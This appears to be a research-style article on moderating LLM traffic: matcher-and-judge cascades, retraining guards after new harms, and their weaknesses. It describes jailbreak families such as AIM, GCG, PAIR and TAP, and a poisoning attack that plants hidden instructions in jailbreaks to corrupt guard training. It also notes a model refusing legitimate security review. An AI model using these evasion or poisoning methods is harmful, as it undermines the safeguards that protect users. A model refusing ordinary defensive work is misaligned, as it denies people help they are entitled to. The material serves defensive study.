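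The same experiment shows that combining safeguards can add little to the best one. The guard model cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. A second kind of attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time against the guard. With all the safeguards combined, the system refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with the 60% that Alotaibi and Ahmed had predicted from testing the safeguards separately. Some of the safeguards alter the prompt before the next one receives it, which may explain the gap. A matcher and a judge that both receive the original request would avoid that problem.

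A matcher and a classifier can also make almost completely different errors. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a matcher that TikTok runs alongside a conventional video classifier. For three new trends in harmful videos, moderators or software chose example videos, and the matcher then found 96–100% of the related ones. The classifier found 3 of 141, 2 of 120 and 2 of 225. Adding the matcher to the live system increased total moderation actions by 10.32%.

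The matcher did well here because it already had examples of each trend and the classifier didn't. Before anyone had chosen those examples, both would probably have missed most of the videos. An LLM judge with a suitable policy might have found many more of the videos than the classifier did, leaving fewer for the matcher to add.

### Blocking matches or clearing the rest

A cascade can use the matcher to block requests, to clear them, or both. If the matcher only blocks close matches and sends everything else to the judge, the system makes the same errors as the "either" rule. It also saves few judge calls, since the matcher in the example would settle only about 2% of traffic.

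The matcher can greatly reduce the number of requests the judge reads only if it also clears requests. Suppose it clears every request far from all harmful entries, and that these make up 90% of harmless requests, 10% of known harms and 70% of novel harms. The judge then reads about a tenth of the traffic and misses 20% of the harmful requests it receives. The system misses 10% + 0.90 × 20% = 28% of known harms and 70% + 0.30 × 20% = 76% of novel ones. The judge alone would miss 20% of each. A better judge would hardly help with novel harms, since most of them never reach it.

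TikTok uses a cascade of this kind. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a router that compares each new video with a bank of high-risk "seed videos" and discards the 97.5% that are not similar enough. A multimodal model with about 7 billion parameters judges the rest. Wang and colleagues put the cost at 1.5% of running that model on every video, even though 2.5% of videos reach it. In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, moderation actions rose by 41% on average and precision improved by 19%.

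These are gains over the company's earlier system, but they don't show how many violations the router discards. All 50,000 test videos came from the router's output, so they could not include any violations it had discarded. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the router leaves "a risk of missed detection". To measure this risk, an operator could send the judge a random sample of what the router clears, but the sample would have to be large. If one cleared item in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 30,000 contains about three harmful items.

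In the TikTok system that runs similarity matching alongside a classifier, matching against known examples can only add to what the system catches, but in the one that runs it before a judge, it limits what the judge can catch.

Google's 2024 system for reviewing advertisements, described in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, also chose what the LLM would see partly by similarity to known violations. It added images from the accounts of advertisers who had broken the rules before. These images didn't have to resemble earlier violations, so the LLM could see a new kind of violation if it came from a known offender. Chat services could use account history in the same way, although it wouldn't help with first-time offenders.

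### Requests far from every entry

If the library also contains harmless entries, the matcher can distinguish requests that resemble ordinary traffic from those that resemble nothing in the library, even though both may be far from every harmful entry. A safer cascade would clear only requests that are close to harmless entries and send those that are far from everything to the judge. A false alarm at this stage adds only one call to the judge, so the operator can set a loose threshold.

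Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, measure this kind of distance with a small language model. They average the model's internal representations of its safe training prompts to get a central point, and do the same for the unsafe ones. The distance from a new prompt *x* to the centre μ of either class is

*d*(*x*) = √((*f*(*x*) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − μ)),

where *f*(*x*) is the prompt's representation and Σ describes how the training prompts vary. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation for less in directions where the training prompts already differ a lot. A prompt is unfamiliar if even the nearer of the two centres is further away than a threshold.

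The method flagged 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreak prompts as unfamiliar, with 96.8% precision. Those figures imply that it also flagged about 3.5% of 954 ordinary prompts, although Yang and colleagues had set the threshold to exclude only 1% of the training prompts. Running a judge on 3.5% of ordinary traffic would be affordable.

But the jailbreaks in the test were easy to recognize as new. The training prompts were all shorter than 100 characters, while the jailbreaks used ciphers, program code, long role-play templates and translation into Zulu. The model had also trained on more than 17,000 other jailbreak prompts as examples of unfamiliar text. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, AdaptiveGuard's detector missed both kinds of misinformation, whose wording looked like ordinary traffic. The toll message could cause the same problem. It may be far from every stored scam, but it's probably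 close to harmless questions about paying a toll, so even the safer cascade would clear it.

Length alone can make a prompt look unfamiliar. *kNNGuard* compares a prompt's representation inside a language model with those of stored examples. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) reports that when all the stored examples are short, the representations of prompts over 1,000 tokens lie in a different region. The method's AUROC on these prompts fell to between 0.51 and 0.60, close to guessing. An operator who routed prompts by their distance from the stored examples would therefore send many long, harmless documents to the judge, unless some of the stored examples were long too.

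Another possible signal is a prediction that the first check has made a mistake. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested this with three guard models on 13 datasets. They trained a small network to use a prompt's embedding and the guard's verdict to predict whether the verdict was right, then tested the network on a dataset left out of training. For gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which was right 69% of the time, the network was only 1.2 percentage points more accurate than assuming that every verdict was right, and it found 29% of the errors. The gain was 3 points for Qwen3Guard and 14 for a weaker Granite Guardian model.

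GPT-5.4, given ten examples, did much better, predicting whether gpt-oss-safeguard was correct with up to 83% accuracy. But anyone who knows a guard's verdict and whether it is right also knows the correct verdict, so GPT-5.4 was in effect judging the prompt itself. An operator who can afford to run GPT-5.4 on every request doesn't need a router.

### Spider-Sense

*Spider-Sense* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a cascade to AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. The agent is instructed to watch for danger in the user's request, its own plan, its next action and the results its tools return. When the agent suspects something, it pauses and passes the suspicious text to a matcher. Like EDDF, the matcher uses a library of attack strategies, not complete prompts. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, the matcher reports a known attack at once. Otherwise,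 an LLM considers the text together with the most similar stored cases.

The system therefore never uses low similarity to clear anything, which avoids the main weakness of TikTok's router. Its weak point is the earlier sensing step, because it checks only what the agent finds suspicious. When Yu and colleagues turned off sensing for the agent's actions, the attack success rate rose by 29.9 points.

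They tested the system on their own benchmark, which contains 437 attacks and 153 harmless cases designed to resemble attacks.

| Agent's model | ASR, no defence | ASR, Spider-Sense | False positives, no defence | False positives, Spider-Sense | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 45.5% | 13.6% | 35.3% | 10.4% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 35.2% | 9.5% | 51.4% | 19.1% | 37% |

The 8% delay that Yu and colleagues emphasize applies to only one of the two models. The fall in false positives is more interesting, since an "either" rule cannot reduce them. In Spider-Sense, the agent receives the result of the check and makes the final decision, so a reassuring result can stop it from refusing a harmless task.

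Yu and colleagues also tested the system with each stage removed. It was faster but much less safe and less precise without the LLM's analysis, and much slower but about as safe without the matcher. The matcher therefore made the system faster but seems to have caught little that the LLM would have missed, as in the case where the "either" rule still misses 20%. It saved time because many of the texts that reached it were known attacks, which would not be true of a matcher that checked all of a public chatbot's traffic.

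### GuardrailAgent

*GuardrailAgent*, from November 2026, reports the most detailed test of a matcher followed by an LLM. The system first compares a request with about 2,400 stored attack prompts. If there is no close match, GPT-4.1 mini checks whether the request follows any strategy summarized from 30 jailbreak papers. A request that passes both checks goes to the protected model, and a third check compares the reply with about 900 replies to earlier attacks.

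With ChatGLM3-6B as the protected model, the two checks on the request caught 93.1% of jailbreak prompts. Adding the check on the reply raised this to 93.9%. Llama Guard 4 caught 67.6% from the request alone and 72.0% with the reply. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4.1 mini, the system's detection rate on requests fell to 85.6%, so the result depends considerably on which LLM the system uses.

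The comparison is uneven because the system flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1%. Llama Guard 4 might have caught many more attacks at a threshold where it also flagged 1.6% of the harmless prompts. Those prompts were also easy, since ChatGPT wrote most of them when asked for legal and harmless prompts.

The paper attributes the false positives to cautious matching, but its two examples suggest that mislabelled entries were partly responsible. A request for a debugging exercise for interns matched a stored prompt that tells the model to act as a coding mentor, and a request for a day's itinerary in Rome matched one that asks for a travel plan. Both stored prompts come from a public collection of jailbreaks, but the published parts look harmless. If the rest is harmless too, removing the two prompts would fix these errors without changing a threshold.

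The system is slow for a cascade. Checking a request takes 6.8 seconds on average, and checking the reply takes another 3.6. A harmless request normally goes through every stage, which costs about $9,000 per million requests. That is more than the estimate for using GPT-5.4 as a single judge on short requests.

In the paraphrase test, 232 prompts got past the matcher after GPT-4o mini swapped synonyms, and the strategy check caught 184 of them. It was therefore a useful second check on prompts altered specifically to fool the matcher. However, the prompts were not altered to fool the strategy check, and an attacker who knew about both checks would try to evade both.

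Rewording made the attacks easier to catch overall. About 99 of the original prompts had passed both checks, compared with 48 of the reworded ones. The paper suggests that rewording weakened patterns the strategy check relies on, but that should have made the prompts harder to catch. Perhaps GPT-4o mini made some of them plainer, or the strategy check gave different verdicts on borderline prompts the second time. An attacker could still submit the original wording, so the lower figure doesn't show that the system resists adaptive attacks better than ordinary ones.

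### Overlap between the library and the test

The system's knowledge bases and its test set come from different published collections, but they share many attack methods. The table gives the proportion of attacks each system detected from the request or the reply, along with related material in the knowledge bases.

| Attack | GuardrailAgent | Llama Guard 4 | Related material |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (fixed role-play template) | 100% | 49.0% | Prompt collection from the same source |
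| Developer mode (fixed template) | 100% | 64.8% | Prompt collection from the same source |
| AutoDAN (automatically varied prompts) | 100% | 71.9% | Paper on the attack |
| GPTFuzz (altered templates) | 100% | 86.3% | None listed |
| Encoding combined with other tricks | 99.4% | 96.7% | Paper on the attack |
| Encoding alone | 98.1% | 100% | Paper on a related attack |
| GCG (optimized text added to the prompt) | 93.8% | 61.9% | Paper and example prompts |
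| WildJailbreak (varied jailbreaks) | 87.5% | 54.0% | None listed |
| TAP (an LLM revises the prompt) | 78.1% | 50.6% | Paper on the attack |
| PAIR (an LLM revises the prompt) | 75.6% | 66.9% | Paper and example prompts |

For seven of the ten attacks, the system had access to the paper that introduced the attack or to prompts from the same source. This is reasonable preparation for known attacks, but it means the 93.1% mostly measures how well the system recognizes them. WildJailbreak is probably the fairest test, and the system led Llama Guard 4 by more than 30 points there, so the overlap doesn't explain its whole advantage. But the library also contains jailbreaks that people had shared online, and some may resemble those in WildJailbreak.

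The overlap also affects the component test, which ran the two request checks separately on nine kinds of attack. The strategy check alone was enough for most of them, but the matcher did better on PAIR and TAP. The paper argues that these prompts are too varied for a summary of a strategy to cover, so comparing specific prompts helps. But the library already contained PAIR prompts, and TAP works in much the same way. The matcher's advantage might disappear with an attack it had no examples of, so the result may not show that the two checks have different weaknesses.

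### Learning from attacks that the matcher missed

The feedback experiment supports this suspicion. It began with empty knowledge bases and used no outside material. Whenever the request checks missed an attack but the reply check caught it, the system added the prompt to the matcher's library. On a mixture of more than 1,400 attacks, the request checks' detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts, averaged over three runs.

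Detection improved fastest for attacks that reuse a template. A few examples brought detection of AIM, developer mode, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz close to 100%, because prompts from the same attack are nearly identical in meaning. Detection improved much less for PAIR and TAP, whose prompts vary more. The matcher was therefore detecting repeated templates, and the experiment didn't include a new kind of harm in ordinary wording. The paper also gives no false positive rate for the growing library, although each added prompt is another entry that a harmless request could match.

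The loop depends on the reply check, which misses most of the attacks that get past the request checks. The paper reports a separate test with full knowledge bases, limited to attacks that had produced harmful replies. The request checks missed 13.7% of these attacks, and the reply check caught only 15.9% of the ones they missed. The other 84% reached the user and added nothing to the library. The reply check does better when the library is empty, because it also receives the easy attacks that a full library would have stopped. As the library fills up, the attacks that still get through are increasingly ones that the reply check misses too, so the system would need another way to find them, such as user reports or human review.

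## Responding after a new harm is first seen

If a chatbot starts receiving requests for toll scam messages and its moderation system lets them through, the operator can add entries to the example library, rewrite the judge's policy or retrain a guard model. These measures can stop later requests of the same kind, but not the ones that arrive before anyone notices the harm.

### Noticing the harm

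Sangfor's security staff learn of new disguises from customers, red-team exercises, recent papers and security forums. They learn of new harms mainly from customers, such as a bank that found the guard letting gambling requests through. Ming and colleagues also built a search for harms that nobody has reported. It measures the average distance between a conversation's embedding and its ten nearest training examples, and keeps the conversation if that distance is greater than the same measure for 99% of the training examples. It then groups the kept conversations into clusters, and a person reviews any cluster with at least 30 conversations.

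If five toll requests arrive each day, it takes six days to collect 30. Retraining the guard takes another 16 hours, during which about three more get through. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours to do this by hand, during which 8 to 19 more would get through. Faster retraining would only reduce the total from 38–49 requests to 33, because most of the requests arrive before retraining begins. The total could be higher, since some toll requests may be too similar to harmless questions about tolls for the search to find.

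*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow et al., 2025) describes a way to find new jailbreaks by their effects instead of their wording. When a reply looks harmful, an LLM separates the jailbreak from the request it carries. The system then combines the jailbreak with ten other requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies, and it found some new kinds that a trained detector had missed. But a plainly worded request for a toll scam contains no jailbreak, and the first step works only if the software already recognizes the reply as harmful.

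### Three ways to stop the next request

Adding a library entry is the quickest response. The operator labels, embeds and stores the reported request, and the matcher can then catch near copies. If the reported request was for a fake message about an unpaid toll, a request for one about an unpaid parcel fee might still get through. The new entry may also make the matcher flag questions about how to pay a toll or whether a toll message is genuine, so the operator may need to store some of those questions as harmless entries. A retrieval-augmented judge can also benefit quickly, as Class-RAG did from its first few hundred added entries.

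An operator can rewrite the judge's policy without any examples of a new scam, by describing it. If the policy already bans deceiving people for money, the judge has misapplied it, and naming the scam may help. But the new wording applies to all traffic at once. A rule against messages that demand payment would also block a plumber's request for help writing to a customer about an overdue bill. The operator can find many such mistakes by running both policies on a sample of past requests and reading those that get different verdicts. If the new rule still causes problems, the operator can restore the old one immediately.

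Retraining takes the most work. At Sangfor, staff spend about two hours confirming the problem and preparing a description with at least 30 examples. LLMs then generate about 4,000 training examples over five hours, half of them harmful. When the harm itself is new, the other half are harmless requests on the same subject, such as requests for material discouraging gambling. Checking and selecting the examples takes three hours, and training the guard on eight powerful processors takes six. Some updates need an extra stage of training, which brings the total to 24 hours.

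| Response | Time | Examples | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library entry | Minutes | One or more | May flag requests on the same topic |
| New policy wording | Minutes to hours, including tests | None, but some for testing | A broad rule affects all traffic at once |
| Retrained guard | 16–24 hours | At least 30 real, about 4,000 synthetic | Depends on the harmless training examples |

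The times for library entries and policies are rough estimates, while those for retraining come from Ming and colleagues.

Retraining at Sangfor reduced the share of harmless requests that the guard flagged. After the gambling update, the guard caught 98.9% of harmful gambling requests, up from 42.6%, and flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones, down from 17.8%. The role-play update cut false positives from 66.9% to 1.7% without reducing recall. This evidence is fairly strong because the test requests came mostly from live traffic and were separate from the examples that started each update.

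But each update did little to improve detection of harms that the guard had not yet been trained on. The guard's F1 on misinformation about physical harm was 71.3 before Sangfor trained it on misinformation about territorial sovereignty, and 70.0 afterwards. It rose to 99.2 only when Sangfor retrained the guard on misinformation about physical harm too.

Sangfor's system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months, while staff had previously handled three or four a month. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The LLMs that wrote the training examples were weak in that language, so the examples were poor.

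### Rapid Response and synthetic variants

This line of work largely starts with *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). *Rapid Response* argued that developers may never build a defence that stops every jailbreak, but could learn to block a whole class of attacks after seeing one or a few examples.

Peng and colleagues used an LLM to generate more examples from observed jailbreaks. The LLM summarizes a jailbreak's strategy, then writes a new prompt that uses the same strategy for a different harmful purpose. They made 1,000 such attempts for each of six strategies, including fictional frames, gradual escalation over several messages, and codes. They gave the observed jailbreaks and their synthetic variants to five defences, along with harmless requests from WildChat.

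The tests measured each defence against further attacks that used the same strategies and against altered versions of those strategies. For example, if the observed attacks used one code, the altered version used another. The table gives the results for one observed example per strategy, averaged over three protected models.

| Defence | Use of the examples | Known strategies | Altered strategies |
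|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | Trains Llama Guard 2 on them | ASR cut by a factor of more than 240 | ASR cut by a factor of more than 15 |
| Text patterns | An LLM writes search patterns that match them | ASR cut by a factor of more than 15 | Much weaker than on known strategies |
| Embedding classifier | Trains logistic regression on their embeddings | Less effective than the fine-tuned guard | Much weaker than on known strategies |
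| Few-shot guard | Shows Llama Guard 2 the five most similar | Less effective than the fine-tuned guard | Smaller loss than for patterns or embeddings |
| Defensive text | An LLM writes a reminder to append to the request | Less effective than the fine-tuned guard | Sometimes better than on known strategies |

Adding synthetic variants, at 1,000 attempts per strategy, cut the fine-tuned guard's average ASR across known and altered strategies from 12% to about 1.3%. The variants roughly halved the embedding classifier's ASR. The guard may have improved more because it learned something about each strategy from seeing it used for many purposes, while the classifier may have mostly learned which region of the embedding space the attacks occupied. An attack in a different code could fall outside that region.

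The few-shot guard is a simple retrieval-augmented judge whose library holds only harmful examples. Its small loss on altered strategies is encouraging but doesn't show that it protects well. In later tests by Xiang and colleagues, it was the weakest of all the defences, well behind the embedding classifier. They didn't test the fine-tuned guard, so its results haven't been checked in the same way.

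All five defences made the system refuse more harmless WildChat requests, though the fine-tuned guard's increase was very small. Peng and colleagues had adjusted the guard's threshold to keep its refusal rate where it was before training. They acknowledge that part of the guard's success may come from fitting WildChat, since its harmless training requests also came from that collection. The guard may do worse on harmless traffic from elsewhere.

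The benchmark also tests new forms of attack, not new harms such as a toll scam message in ordinary wording. The training and test prompts had different harmful purposes, but these all came from one older collection of plainly harmful requests, which Llama Guard 2 would probably have recognized if they had not been disguised.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the operator can identify successful jailbreaks afterwards. They also say it is unsuitable as the only defence if a single harmful answer could do great damage, because that answer might be the one that reveals the new attack. The method suits harms that require many exchanges with the chatbot, or that attackers first try out on minor requests.

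### Later work on retraining

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections for its more capable models. Other researchers have made the retraining continuous.

Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and ordinary requests from 2023 and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Weekly retraining prevented most of this increase. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the unchanged detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks, while the retrained one caught 99.7%, whether it learned from its own labels or from human ones.

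Self-labelling worked because the attacks changed slowly. Most of the jailbreaks in the test came from daily samples of one website, weighted by popularity, so the same templates recurred with different harmful requests inserted. A detector that misses an entirely new attack would label it harmless and then train on that label, which could make the mistake harder to correct. The method also needs enough human labels at the start. With only a week of them, the self-labelling detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% when people labelled everything.

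*DARWIN* (2026) prepares a guard for attacks before they occur, rather than responding to them. One model keeps inventing and combining jailbreak strategies, and the guard trains on the results. The guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe items across nine benchmarks, though this figure means little without a false positive rate. If the attacking model invents a disguise before a real attacker does, the guard may stop the attacker's first use of it. The method offers less protection against new harms, because the attacking model searches for new disguises rather than new kinds of harm.

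A case from June 2026 shows how hard it can be to block a reported technique without blocking ordinary work. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic switched off both models for all customers on 12 June. According to accounts that the software developer Willison (2026) collected on his blog, Fable 5 had refused to review code for security issues but complied when testers asked it to fix the code.

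The models were back by 1 July. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". But Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the government's report, argued that the requests were normal defensive work and that a model can't refuse them without becoming worse at fixing bugs. The 99% figure is a recall rate for one technique and doesn't show how many ordinary requests from programmers the classifier also blocks.

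### Retrieved examples for the answering model

*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adapts to new attacks without retraining. The system stores harmful requests paired with safe replies. When a user sends a request, it retrieves the four most similar pairs and adds them to the prompt of the model that will answer.

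The examples therefore steer the answering model but don't produce a moderation verdict. The operator gets no score to compare with a threshold and no flagged request to review, so the system can't help staff notice an attack under way.

In a preliminary study, four examples of an attack brought its average success rate on three small models below 10%. The researchers then checked whether retrieval could find the right examples in a store of up to 50,000 entries. For two of the three attacks, nearly all the retrieved entries showed the right attack after the researchers added 8 to 16 examples of it. Retrieval was less accurate for requests translated into another language, partly because the store already contained other multilingual prompts.

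With 100 examples of each attack, the full system reduced the average attack success rate from 13.3% to 0% for translated requests, from 58.3% to 9.7% for requests hidden inside other tasks, and from 53.4% to 20.4% for prompts that tell the model to add a warning instead of refusing. Retrieval had been nearly perfect for the warning prompts, so the remaining failures there probably came from models answering despite being given relevant examples. One model still gave harmful answers to 32.6% of these prompts, down from 42.9% without the defence.

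The system adds four examples of refusals to every request, even harmless ones. Chen, Wei and colleagues found little overall change in the models' scores on programming, mathematics and general knowledge. But these test questions seldom sound dangerous, so they don't show whether the system refuses more harmless questions that do, such as those about toll scams or killing a Python process. The system also took two thirds longer to answer a set of general knowledge questions, 81.4 seconds instead of 48.9.

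### Poisoned examples

A system that learns from attacks gives attackers some influence over what it learns. Huang and colleagues tested this on Rapid Response by submitting working jailbreaks that also contained hidden instructions for the LLM that writes the synthetic variants. That LLM then produced the training examples the attacker wanted, and the system labelled them all as harmful.

The attacker can use this to make the guard flag harmless requests or miss harmful ones. If the examples are in fact harmless requests on a chosen subject, the guard learns to flag that subject. If the examples always lack a particular theme, the guard learns to treat that theme as a sign of safety, and the attacker can later add it to harmful requests. Poisoning 1% of the training data, which took 18 submitted jailbreaks, raised the false positive rate on the chosen subject to as much as 100%. In the second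 attack, the guard missed up to 96% of harmful requests that included the theme.

When Huang and colleagues targeted five academic subjects one at a time, the guard flagged an average of 77.8% of questions on the targeted subject but only 4.7% of questions on other subjects. An operator checking general traffic might not notice this if few users asked about the targeted subject.

The defences Huang and colleagues tried helped but didn't fully solve the problem. An LLM that screened submitted jailbreaks missed about 10% of the poisoned ones and rejected 4% of the clean ones. When a model trained to resist hidden instructions wrote the variants, false positives on legal questions fell from 98% to 0%. But the attack used fixed instructions, and an attacker who adapted them to the defence might do better. Huang and colleagues conclude that learning quickly from a few attacks conflicts with resisting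 manipulation, because generating variants of a poisoned example also multiplies the poison.

Ming and colleagues still require a person to confirm each new threat, partly to make poisoning harder, but GuardrailAgent's feedback loop needs no human approval to add the attacks it catches. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that update themselves, calls the safety of the evidence behind guard updates an unresolved problem and recommends checks on how examples enter later versions.

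Poisoning would probably do less lasting damage to a plain matcher than to a trained guard. A bad entry affects only requests close to it, and the operator can trace the false positives to that entry and delete it. To repair a poisoned guard, the operator has to work out which examples caused the problem, then restore an earlier version or retrain.

### Upkeep of libraries and policies

Honest mistakes are probably more common than sabotage. Piet and colleagues examined 2,674 prompts labelled as jailbreaks in a public collection and found only 938 that would work as general-purpose jailbreaks. Many of the others were explicit role-play stories, and some were harmless or borderline requests. An operator who loaded such a collection into a library would cause false matches like the one GuardrailAgent made with the request for a day in Rome.

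Synthetic variants can also contain errors. In one example from Peng and colleagues, the LLM was supposed to write a disguised request for bomb-making instructions but wrote a request for a device to warn a community of an emergency. A guard trained on that request with a "harmful" label could learn to flag emergency planning. To catch such errors, Sangfor's system checks each example against a description of the new threat and sends faulty ones back for rewriting.

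Labels and rules also go out of date. The policy revision in Lu and colleagues' study changed the labels of a fifth of the posts. If an operator rewrites the judge's policy but doesn't update the library, the matcher and the judge may enforce different rules. A guard model trained on the old labels will also apply the old rules until it is retrained. Recording which policy version each label came from would make it easier to find the entries that need relabeling.

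Harmless traffic changes as well. Once the news covers toll scams, more people will ask chatbots about them, and an entry that caused few false positives in its first week may cause many in its second month. Operators can look for and remove entries that mostly match harmless requests. Sangfor tests each retrained guard on earlier threats and doesn't release it if F1 has dropped by more than five points on any of them.

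Finally, a library of real requests may contain users' personal details. Someone who asks whether a toll message is genuine may paste in a name, a phone number or a licence plate, and storing the question as a harmless entry would store those details too. Piet and colleagues had to build their dataset from public sources because privacy rules prevented them from using chatbot companies' own traffic. An operator could store synthetic variants and delete the originals, but would then have no real requests to check the variants against.
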